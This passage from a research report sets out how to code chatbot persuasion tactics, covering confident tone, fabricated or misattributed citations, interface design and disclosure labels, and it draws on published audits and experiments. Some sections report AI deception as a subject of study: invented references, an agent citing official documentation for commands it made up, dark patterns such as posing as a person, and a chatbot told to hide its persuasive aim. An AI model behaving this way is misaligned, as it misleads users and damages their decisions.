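Leaving tone out keeps the authority label clear. Coders apply it only to appeals to third parties or to the chatbot's own expertise, and they don't have to argue about whether a paragraph sounds expert. This is reasonable if a study is only about which arguments a chatbot makes. But the experiments with hedges show that tone can greatly change how people respond, and the codes would stay the same even if a chatbot switched from "maybe" to "certainly" in every answer.

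Rating tone on a scale keeps that information. The scale could run from 0 for a reply that mostly hedges, to 1 for plain statements, to 2 for explicit certainty. The hedged moth reply would score 0 and the confident one 2. Coders would need examples of mixed cases, such as a reply that is certain about the temperature but unsure about the time. They would also need to rate tone separately from authority, so that a confident reply that cites nobody doesn't raise the authority count.

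Counting words automatically is quick but ignores context, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own counts. A program that searches for maximizers would count "completely" in "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", an opening phrase that nobody relied on in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Human coders or a language model can use the whole sentence to classify it as an expression of doubt.

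Recording tone only when confidence exceeds accuracy picks out the cases where tone misleads people, and leaves out justified confidence, such as a chatbot saying that two plus two is definitely four. But one wrong answer doesn't prove overconfidence, since a speaker who sounds 95 percent sure and is right 95 percent of the time will still be wrong about once in twenty answers. Comparing confidence with accuracy requires a set of checked answers, so it can't produce a label for a single reply. It also doesn't work for opinions, such as whether a government should raise taxes, though a coder can still check the facts a chatbot uses to support them.

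This rule also has the same problem as labelling only false claims of competence. The count would change with the model's accuracy, even if the model's wording stayed the same. Readers may not notice the difference that the code records. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The code could therefore be useful for judging harm but poor at predicting persuasion.

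Rating tone on its own scale is the best general option. Researchers who have checked the answers can then calculate overconfidence for the whole set and report it beside the average tone rating.

### Comparing persuasive and ordinary replies

A tone rating means little without a baseline, because chatbots may sound confident whether or not their replies are meant to persuade. Suppose coders find a confident tone in 90 of 100 replies from a chatbot instructed to persuade, and in 88 of 100 ordinary replies from the same chatbot. The instruction made almost no difference to the tone, so the high count in the persuasive replies doesn't show that confidence was a persuasive tactic.

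Training may explain some of this. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers train models on the preferences of people who like long, detailed explanations, so the models learn to write convincingly even when they are likely to be wrong. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, it tends to produce text that supports it. Neither explanation requires a goal of persuading the user. If a model always uses a confident tone, that tone is closer to a constant feature of the conversation than to a persuasive tactic.

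A confident tone can affect people even when it is constant. Researchers have to vary it to measure its effect, for example by adding hedges at random, as Kim and colleagues did.

To learn whether a chatbot changes its tone when it tries to persuade, researchers should give the same model the same questions with and without an instruction to persuade, and compare replies of similar length. Comparing its messages with human ones can't show this. Liu and colleagues found that Claude wrote longer and more complex messages than people typing in a chat window, but Claude may write that way even when it isn't trying to persuade.

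A baseline for tone also has to match on topic. In the 2026 experiments, the control group talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. Those chats were suitable for measuring attitude change, but a coder who used them as a baseline for tone might only find that people and chatbots hedge differently on political topics than on neutral ones.

Coders can also look for changes in confidence within a conversation. Suppose a chatbot says that freezing "probably" kills moth eggs, the user objects, and the chatbot replies that it "definitely" does, without adding any evidence. Chatbots' usual confidence doesn't explain that change, so coders have more reason to treat it as a tactic than they would a confident tone that never varies.

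## How should fabricated and misattributed citations be coded?

When a user objects, a chatbot can cite a source instead of sounding more certain. Because a transcript doesn't show whether the source is genuine, coders need to record that the chatbot invoked an authority and, separately, whether the citation is accurate.

### Five ways a citation can fail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether talking to houseplants makes them grow. In this invented example, a botanist called Nair has run a twelve-week trial in which ferns that heard recorded speech grew slightly faster than ferns kept in silence.

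| Case | What the chatbot writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | "Harmon and Voss (2021) found that speech doubles growth." | There is no such paper |
| Misattributed citation | "Nair found that ferns grow best with a woman's voice." | Nair didn't compare voices |
| Overstated finding | "Nair proved that speech makes houseplants grow much faster." | Nair found a slight effect, in ferns |
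| Irrelevant source | "Talking works. In a 2020 survey, most plant owners said they do it." | The survey is real but didn't measure growth |
| Vague reference | "Studies show that talking helps." | There is no source to check |

Strictly speaking, an overstated finding is also misattributed, because Nair never claimed a large effect. A separate code is still useful because an overstatement exaggerates a real result, while other misattributions lead the reader to believe in a result that doesn't exist. Coders can ask whether toning the sentence down would make it accurate. "Speech made ferns grow slightly faster" is accurate, so the original is an overstatement. Milder wording would not make the claim about women's voices accurate.

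Checking that a link works is not enough to catch a misattributed citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studied deep research systems, in which several AI agents search, take notes and write a long report. One agent invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands that don't appear in Google's official documentation, and cited that documentation, with a working link, as its source.

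Jones and colleagues tag irrelevant facts as "misleading facts". Their example, which happens to mention an authority, is that the World Health Organization keeps records of how many people live in each hemisphere. That may be true, but it doesn't show which hemisphere has more people. Relevance seems harder to code than falsehood. The two human raters agreed much less on misleading statements (kappa 0.36) than on false ones (0.76), though the misleading category also covers omissions and misdirection.

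In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) audited ten models without web search and found no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. His program only recognised a reference if it had at least two of three features: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and a publication identifier. It would have missed "a NASA study found", which a persuasion coder would want to label, so vague references like this may still be common in ordinary conversation.

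### Separating the appeal from its accuracy

Under Jones and colleagues' tagging prompt, an invented "pilots confirm" can get the tags for both authority and false statements. But the tags describe whole conversations. If a persuader accurately cites NASA and then gives a false figure for the size of Jupiter, the conversation gets the same two tags as one with imaginary pilots. The published results also combine false statements with faulty reasoning and faulty maths into one category, which appeared in 50.9 percent of conversations with an LLM persuader. These figures therefore don't show how many of the authority appeals were invented. To count them, coders have to attach the accuracy code to each citation.

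Jaidka and Ahmed's figure for outside sources in covert AI comments on Reddit has a similar limit, because their label doesn't record whether the sources were real.

Coders also need separate codes for whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked both in citations from models answering biomedical research questions. The table covers only citations to publications or trials that exist. A language model that read titles and abstracts judged whether they supported the claims.

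| Model | Real citations | Supported the claim | Partly supported it | Wrong source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

A coder who checked only whether the sources exist would have passed all of these. The exact percentages are uncertain because a second judging model put DeepSeek-V4's share of wrong sources at 7.6 percent, and some papers may have supported the claim in a section that neither judge read.

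A citation can also be wrong when the claim is true. In another case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, an agent took figures from several documents but cited only an OECD report that didn't support them. The figures may have been correct, but a reader who trusted them because of the OECD's name would be relying on the wrong authority.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found many such mismatches in medical answers, where models had to support each claim with quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of its claims. The figure rose to 85.1 percent when a judging model searched everything else Opus had read for the missing evidence. A coder who treated the unsupported claims as fabricated would have been wrong about most of them.

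### Checking a citation step by step

1. Locate the source by opening the link or searching for the title.
2. Confirm the author and date against the source itself.
3. Find the passage that the chatbot seems to rely on.
4. Judge whether the passage supports the chatbot's sentence fully, partly or not at all, and whether the sentence bears on the chatbot's conclusion.
5. If something prevents one of these steps, record "could not be checked" and note which step it was.

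Software can do part of the search. Naser's program looks up each reference in three academic databases and scores the best match out of 100:

score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement

The program confirms any reference that scores 80 or more. A reference with the right title and year but entirely the wrong authors would be confirmed, because it scores 60 for the title, 0 for the authors and 20 for the year. Coders should therefore check the author and date separately.

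Wrong details don't prove that a source is fabricated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier audits and reports that when models cite real papers, they get the title right most often and the DOI, a code that identifies a paper online, least often. A coder who checks only the DOI might therefore conclude that a real paper doesn't exist. Recognising the author's name isn't enough to confirm that a paper is real, because fabricated references often combine real researchers with invented titles.

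A search can also miss a real source. Naser had a language model with web access recheck 75 references that his program had classed as hallucinated, and it found that 8 of them were real. "No record found" is therefore a safer code than "fabricated". But a coder who finds a title only in other papers' reference lists hasn't located the source. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in research papers and estimated that almost 147,000 of the references from 2025 alone were to works that don't exist.

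In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separate invented web addresses from pages that have disappeared. If a link doesn't work, they look for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the chatbot probably invented the address, but the archive doesn't hold every page. Some sites block automated visitors, so coders should try a blocked link in an ordinary browser before calling it dead.

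Coders need to search the whole source for the relevant passage. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that checking only the beginning of a text makes citations look unsupported several times more often than they are. Because of paywalls, coders without library access would probably also record many more citations as uncheckable. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find 102 known articles on a weather pattern. One tool, Codex, found 42 on the open web and 82 after the researchers logged in to a university library.

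An LLM tagger can help judge whether a source supports a claim, but researchers should test it on realistic mistakes. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness* describes an automated check set to catch 90 percent of bad citations in test cases that paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. It caught only 37 percent of the harder cases that people had labelled as unsupported. Models can also exaggerate how relevant a source is to a topic. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of their articles, the tools classed 40 to 79 percent of passing mentions of the weather pattern as substantial.

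### Coding a reply with five citations

Here is an invented reply to the question about houseplants:

> Yes, it's worth talking to your plants. Nair's 2018 trial found that ferns grew slightly faster when they heard speech. Nair adds that the effect lasted for years. Lund and Achebe (2022) found the same in cacti. The Danish Fern Society says that talking doubles growth. Ortega's handbook of indoor plants recommends ten minutes a day.

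All five citations count as appeals to third-party authority. The table shows the results of checking them.

| Citation | What the coder finds | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nair, faster growth | The trial reports this, but it came out in 2019 | Holds, with a date error |
| Nair, lasting effect | The trial ended after twelve weeks | Misattributed |
| Lund and Achebe | Nothing in the databases or on the web | No record found |
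| Danish Fern Society | Its website says that talking "may help a little" | Overstated |
| Ortega | The book exists, but no library nearby has a copy | Could not be checked |

The reply contains five appeals to authority, each with a citation. The coder confirmed one citation, found that three were fabricated or misattributed, and couldn't check the other. The error rate is therefore 60 percent of all five citations, or 75 percent of the four the coder could check. Researchers should report how many citations they couldn't check, so that readers can calculate both figures.

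A single label for false authority would count all three cases but hide the difference between them. The society gives the chatbot's advice mild support, while the cactus study probably doesn't exist.

### How often chatbots get citations wrong

A model without web search writes references from what it learned in training, so it can easily invent them. A model with search has real pages to cite but can still misreport them. Audits of the two kinds of model measure different failures, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

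Naser audited models without search, and Rao and colleagues audited models with it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with search, and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages.

| Audit | Web search | What counted as a failure | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
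| Naser | No | Reference without a confirmed database match | 11.4–56.8% |
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | Dead link with no archived copy | 3.0–13.3% |
| Seo and colleagues | Yes | Citation that misrepresents a real page | 12.3–44.9% |

Naser's rates are probably too high. His program missed some real references altogether, and he counts "probable" matches as hallucinated, though 71 of the 75 that he had rechecked were real. He tested mostly small models, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. Newer models weren't always better. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, 56.8 percent, compared with 48.8 percent for the older Haiku 3.5. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent references than when it asked for classic ones.

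In Rao and colleagues' audit, the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest. When the researchers gave three later models a tool for testing links, under 1 percent of the links in the models' final answers were dead. Such a tool can't detect misattribution, because the misreported page still loads.

Across all the models that Seo and colleagues tested, 30.6 percent of citations misrepresented the page. They call most of these "fabricated", meaning that the page is real but doesn't contain the claim. This report calls such citations misattributed. The researchers used a language model to classify every citation, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. They could retrieve only 58.3 percent of the cited pages, so the rate of misrepresentation among the rest is unknown.

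Estimates vary a lot between audits. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11 percent of 98,020 claims, roughly a third of Seo and colleagues' rate. Xu's team counted claims while Seo's counted citations, and the two teams judged support differently. Older figures are mainly of historical interest. Walters and Wilder, whom Naser cites, found in 2023 that 55 percent of references from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent from GPT-4 were fabricated.

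A source's prestige doesn't indicate that a citation is accurate. In Seo and colleagues' data, GPT-5 drew 41.8 percent of its citations from official institutions, but 42.3 percent of its citations misrepresented the cited page. A Claude Haiku model relied much more on blogs and social media, but only 12.3 percent of its citations misrepresented the page. A coder who rated authority by the standing of the source would rank GPT-5's citations above the Haiku model's.

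A chatbot that cites sources more often isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8 percent of its answers about the news and was accurate in 85.0 percent. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the models tested, in 84.7 percent of answers, but was accurate in 93.7 percent.

### Do bad citations still raise trust?

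*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links from a Google search related to the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address.

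People rated their trust in the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. In an analysis that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27.

Ding and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. Subtracting 0.27 from 0.39 leaves a gain of about 0.13 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are.

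It's also unclear why random links lowered trust, since most people never looked at them. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 (9.8 percent) of the 1,976 answers that had one. When they hovered over random links, they still rated the answer 7.55 on average, which isn't low enough to explain the whole drop. The people who got random links may have been a little less trusting to begin with.

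The 9.8 percent is also an upper limit on how often participants opened links, because they had to move the mouse over a link before opening it. People may check more when a decision matters to them, and may behave differently in apps that display the source's name or logo. But if this rate is at all typical, most readers respond to a citation without knowing what the source contains.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected preferences from a larger group. Visitors to their website asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. The researchers gathered about 12,000 votes in the spring of 2025 and estimated how strongly features of an answer were associated with winning votes. They used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations.

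| Feature of the answer | Association with winning |
|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant |

When two answers are otherwise equally matched, an answer that leads by one unit on the researchers' standardised scale has a 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b)) chance of winning, where b is the number in the table. A one-unit lead in irrelevant citations therefore raises the chance from 50 to about 57 percent, and an equal lead in supporting citations raises it by almost the same amount.

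These figures suggest that voters didn't distinguish much between citations that supported a claim and citations that didn't. They don't show that irrelevant citations caused people to prefer an answer, because voters also preferred longer answers, which have more room for citations of every kind. A vote for the better answer also doesn't measure trust or persuasion.

If readers respond mainly to the presence of a citation, the authority label may predict persuasion better than the accuracy code. Researchers still need the accuracy code to tell whether the persuasion rested on real evidence.

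### Is a false citation a tactic, a deception or an error?

Researchers disagree about whether a false citation can be manipulative if nobody meant it to mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as intentional and covert. On that view, a reference that a model invents by accident is just an error. El-Sayed and colleagues' own definition doesn't mention intent, so an invented medical trial could meet it even if the model had no intentions.

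Park and colleagues define AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". One false citation can't show that a model does this systematically, so coders would need many conversations to see whether its false citations form a pattern.

Some evidence suggests that fabricated citations are mostly errors. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 28 to 29 percent of its references on less familiar mental disorders but only 6 percent on major depression. This pattern would fit a model that guesses when its training data included little research on a subject. But someone fabricating references on purpose might also do so more often on obscure subjects, where readers are less likely to notice.

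A chatbot trained on votes like those in Search Arena could learn to add citations because they win votes, whether or not they support its claims, and without anyone planning it. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent would call this a fault in the training, but El-Sayed and colleagues could call the resulting answers manipulative if they were likely to damage people's decisions.

Coders can't determine intent from the text alone. They can see what the chatbot cited and what it claimed the source said, and they can check elsewhere whether the source exists and supports the claim. But in a deep research system, for example, the model that writes the report may repeat a false citation from another agent's notes, and the finished text won't show where the mistake began.

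The chatbot's instructions provide some evidence. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues told the LLM that it was authorised to lie, so an invented survey of pilots would at least have served the goal they gave it. But that wouldn't show that the model had any record of the survey being false. Human persuaders in the study made false statements about as often as LLMs did (in 49.3 percent of conversations, compared with 50.9 percent for LLMs), and some of them presumably believed their mistaken physics.

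Researchers who run the chatbot themselves can compare its rate of false citations with and without an instruction to persuade, as they can for tone. If the instruction raises the rate, fabrication is part of how the model persuades and not only a background error. Coders working from an existing transcript can check how the chatbot responds when a user challenges a citation. If the user says they can't find Lund and Achebe's cactus paper and the chatbot insists that it exists, the coder can record that the chatbot repeated the citation after a challenge, without deciding whether it was lying.

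## Does presentation design count as a tactic?

Presentation design is how an app displays an answer, as distinct from the answer's content. It includes whether a citation appears as a bare number, an underlined title or a card with a hospital's logo.

### Who controls each feature

What a user sees can depend on the model, the developer that builds the model and the app around it, and the operator that runs a particular chatbot. One company may be both developer and operator.

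| Feature | Who usually decides | Common exception |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, bullets, bold text and tables | Model | An operator can tell the model to use them |
| Source links and logos | Developer | The model may pick the sources |
| Badges | Developer | A law may require a label |
| Displayed reasoning | Developer | The model writes the reasoning itself |
| Disclaimers | Developer | The model may add its own |
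| Product name and avatar | Operator | On Character.AI, users create the characters |
| Professional title | Operator | The model may give itself one |

Suppose someone asks a pet-care app whether a cat can eat tuna every day. In this invented example, the screen shows a photo of a man in a white coat, followed by:

> **Dr Finn, feline nutrition** ✓ Sources checked
>
> *Compared feeding guidelines for 14 seconds*
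>
> **Verdict: not every day**
>
> - **Mercury:** Tuna contains more of it than smaller fish do.
> - **Vitamins:** Tuna alone doesn't give a cat everything it needs.

Under the text are the logos of a veterinary college and an animal hospital. A researcher who saves the reply as plain text gets only this:

> Verdict: not every day. Mercury: Tuna contains more of it than smaller fish do. Vitamins: Tuna alone doesn't give a cat everything it needs.

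A coder would find no authority appeal in the plain text, because it mentions no expert, study or institution and the chatbot doesn't vouch for itself. But the cat's owner saw a doctor's title, a white coat, a badge and two institutions.

The model's raw output would preserve some of this, because models usually mark bold text and bullets with symbols such as asterisks and hyphens. It wouldn't include the title, photo, badge or logos if the app added them. The researcher needs a screenshot or a record of the interface to recover those.

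### Why design might count

Presentation design can supply the titles and trappings that Cialdini described, even if the chatbot claims nothing. If Dr Finn wrote "I'm a vet who specialises in cats", a coder would label it a self-claim. The operator conveys much the same thing by printing a title above the message, so counting one and ignoring the other seems arbitrary.

The MAIN model, which Lan and colleagues use, also supports counting design as a tactic, since the cues it describes can come from the interface as well as the message.

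El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation may also include design. It covers outputs "generated and communicated to users in a manner likely to convince them", and layout is part of how an app communicates an answer. But they wrote the definition mainly for text, so applying it to a logo stretches it.

A title beside a name can make a message more credible. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people medical posts in the style of X. People found posts more credible when the sender's display name included "Dr." or "MD", and the two titles worked about equally well. Neither a relevant background in the sender's profile nor a link to a scientific source made a significant difference.

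The researchers also estimated how far a post moved readers towards full trust in a medical statement:

new trust = (1 − w) × old trust + w

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and w is the weight that readers gave the sender. The average w was 0.183 for senders with a title and 0.003 for those without. A reader who started at 0.5 would therefore move to about 0.59 after a post from a "Dr." and would barely move after one from an untitled sender.

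Those senders appeared to be people, and readers could assume that a person with a title had earned it. An experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) is closer to the chatbot case because it labelled medical answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. The labels had little effect overall, but people trusted accurate AI-written answers more when the label credited a doctor. The doctor label did not raise trust in inaccurate AI-written answers.

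### Experiments on links, reasoning and formatting

The best evidence that design matters independently of wording comes from a large experiment on AI search. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. They varied what appeared with the answers:

- **Reference links** raised trust and willingness to share the answer, whether the links were valid or not.
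- **Coloured highlighting** of the AI's confidence lowered trust, even when it marked confident passages as well as uncertain ones.
- **User ratings** raised trust when most users had supposedly found the answer helpful, and lowered it when few had.

A plain-text transcript of the answers would look the same with or without the highlighting and ratings.

Li and colleagues' experiment on medical posts found no effect of links, perhaps because it was too small to detect one or because people read social media differently. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that showing sources increased trust in factual and technical answers, but people largely ignored sources when the question was subjective.

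Showing more evidence can also make people more sceptical. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (d = 0.44, a small to medium effect), but they didn't rely on it significantly less. People may find a row of logos reassuring but notice what could be wrong when they see a detailed list of claims.

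Some of these effects may not last. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated chatbot answers shown with different indicators of factuality. Confidence labels and source labels scored highest at first, though the differences were small. Once people learned which answers were correct, the indicators made little difference.

Displayed reasoning can also make people more willing to follow an AI. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions with an AI's help. In the second half of the task, participants had each candidate's score for personality fit, which they knew the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI 81.3 percent of the time when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7 percent when they saw extensive reasoning, compared with 77.3 percent when they saw only a message that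 the AI was thinking.

The extra trust came with a smaller gain in accuracy. Knowing the personality score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, but by 15.0 points among those who saw extensive reasoning.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on hard science and maths problems. The AI was right on half of the problems, and each group had 25 people. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the study's published accuracy rates.

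| What appeared with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this, since full reasoning made people accept many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones. The results for arguments written to support the answer fit their conclusion better. The groups were small, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

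Developers decide whether to display a chatbot's reasoning, but users may respond to the arguments in it, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of design.

The evidence on formatting is weaker. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes on Compar:IA, a French government-backed site similar to Search Arena. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the two features most consistently associated with winning. But the bold text wasn't randomly assigned, and longer answers tend to contain more of it. People may also prefer bold text because it's easier to scan, not because it looks authoritative.

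Formatting can also affect an LLM tagger. In examples from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 chose one answer over another, then switched when bold text or lists were added to the other.

### Why design might not count

Design affects people, but that doesn't make it a tactic. Dr Finn's title was on the screen before the owner asked about tuna, and it would still be there if they asked about fleas. No message draws attention to it.

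The title is also the same for every user, whatever they write. That makes it a condition of the conversation, not a tactic, though conditions can persuade people too, as the uniform did in Bickman's experiment.

Coders also can't label design features that their transcripts leave out. This gap in the record doesn't prove that design isn't a tactic, but it could lead a team working from screenshots and a team working from plain text to report different amounts of authority in the same conversations.

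The most serious problem with counting Dr Finn's badge is that every reply would become an authority appeal, even one that only says "Hello". Counting a chatbot's status in every turn has the same problem.

A count that includes presentation design could also penalise useful features. A developer could lower it by removing source links, which would make the chatbot's claims harder for users to check.

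### When dark-pattern researchers call design manipulative

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines dark patterns as design practices that "implicitly manipulate a user's behavior against their intention", often for profit. Under this definition, a design that makes an answer look credible is a dark pattern only if it also works against what the user is trying to do.

Suppose the cat's owner wants to find out whether the cat needs to see a vet. The white coat works against that aim if it convinces them that they have already consulted one, but a link to a veterinary college that helps them check the answer does not. A coder who has only a screenshot can't distinguish these cases, because doing so requires knowing what the owner wanted and how the design affected them.

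DarkBench itself mostly avoids this difficulty by testing what chatbots write. It uses 660 prompts designed to elicit six patterns:

- favouring the developer's own brand
- building a false friendship to keep users
- reinforcing users' beliefs dishonestly
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it

Across 14 models, the patterns appeared in 48 percent of conversations on average. None of the six patterns is an appeal to authority, but the label for posing as a person would cover a chatbot that says "I'm a vet". The benchmark's annotators saw only the prompt and the model's answer, so they could miss parts of the app's design, such as the name "Dr Finn" printed above the message.

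Kran and colleagues also state that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. A model's outputs can show favouritism, but not that anyone planned it. The researchers themselves suggest that models from the same company behave alike partly because their training data is similar. Likewise, a coder can record that an app shows a badge without assuming that the company added it to persuade people.

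### Coding formatting by message and recording the interface

A practical compromise is to code the formatting the model generates in each message and record interface features as study conditions. For Dr Finn's reply, the coder would record a bold verdict and two bullets, and the study's record would include the title, photo, badge, reasoning line and logos.

The formatting code should be separate from the authority code, because bullets may only make a list easier to read, and a table may be the clearest way to compare two medicines. A bold heading that reads "Expert verdict" is an authority appeal because of its words, and would still be one without the bold text.

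A coder can't infer how often a feature changes from who made it. If an operator tells the model to begin every reply with a bold verdict, the model generates the formatting, but the formatting never varies. The coder can still count the formatting as a tactic, but the operator's instruction belongs in the record of conditions.

An app may show a "Sources checked" badge on only some answers. The researcher should then record the badge message by message, because recording it once for the whole study would not show which answers had it. The badge is still an interface feature, so the researcher should not count it among the chatbot's authority appeals.

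Source links often need two entries, one for the text and one for the interface. If the model writes "the veterinary college advises against daily tuna", the coder labels the statement an appeal to third-party authority. The coder notes the college's logo under the answer separately, in the interface record. If the logo appears but the text never mentions the college, the coder makes only the interface entry.

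This compromise makes the coding consistent and gives other researchers what they need to investigate whether a company uses design to persuade people, but it doesn't settle that question. Measuring a badge's effect on readers takes an experiment because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, conversation records show what users write next but mostly not what they privately believe.

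### Labelling the source or disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran such an experiment on disclosure labels in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They wanted to test the thinking behind Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to make sure people who interact directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, know it is an AI. It doesn't prescribe a particular design.

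The experiment ran in the last week of July with 1,500 UK adults. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies, talked to a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to argue for the policy with facts, studies and expert opinions, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All participants knew the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

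The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The chatbot didn't know which group anyone was in.

| Group | People | What they saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 509 | No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | An official EU "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points |
| AI label and aim | 497 | The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

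The shifts are measured on a 100-point scale. In both labelled groups, the disclosure filled a card that participants had to keep open for at least ten seconds, and a shorter version stayed above and below the chat. The third group's card stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions and disclosed that it had been told to hide its goal.

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for participants' initial views, the researchers estimated its effect at 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). Before collecting data, they had decided to treat anything within 3.7 points of zero as equivalent to no effect. The label also had practically no effect on warmth towards the chatbot or perceived manipulation.

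Revealing the aim and instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect. The table compares the group that saw them with the group that saw only the AI label. Standardised effects express each difference in standard deviations, so they can be compared across scales.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy | 0–100 | −6.83 | −0.25 |
| Awareness of persuasion | 1–7 | +0.71 | 0.49 |
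| Perceived manipulation | 1–7 | +0.62 | 0.36 |
| Arguing against the chatbot | 1–7 | +0.49 | 0.31 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 0–100 | −5.02 | −0.22 |
| Anger | 1–7 | +0.13 | 0.11 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | 1–7 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| Support for penalties against the campaign | 1–7 | +0.35 | 0.28 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for anger. The estimated effect on persuasion went in the same direction for all 60 policies.

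The AI label probably failed because it told people something they already knew. They had noticed it, as 97.8 percent of those who saw only that label remembered it. But even in the control group, 98 percent said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent falsely remembered seeing a label. The experiment shows that reminding people the chatbot was a machine did little to change their response, but being a machine could still give a chatbot authority.

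The longer disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal that aim all at once, so it is unclear which of these mattered most. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide something might make people suspicious even if its aim seems harmless.

The effect could also differ outside the experiment. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas someone who sees such a warning from a real campaign can leave. People may also stop noticing a disclosure they see every day. And the researchers chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other topics.

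Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors, may be a better model for persuasive chatbots than a label that only identifies them as AI. They also recommend making disclosures of purpose binding and open to audit, since an operator could misstate its aim.

The experiment gives coders a strong reason to record the interface. The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups, including to cite studies and experts, so counts of its authority appeals would probably be similar. Without a record of the disclosures, a researcher couldn't explain why the chatbot was half as persuasive in one group. The users' messages would offer a clue, since 15.5 percent of the people who learned the chatbot's aim openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1 percent of the control group.

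## How reliable are authority codes, and do they predict persuasion?

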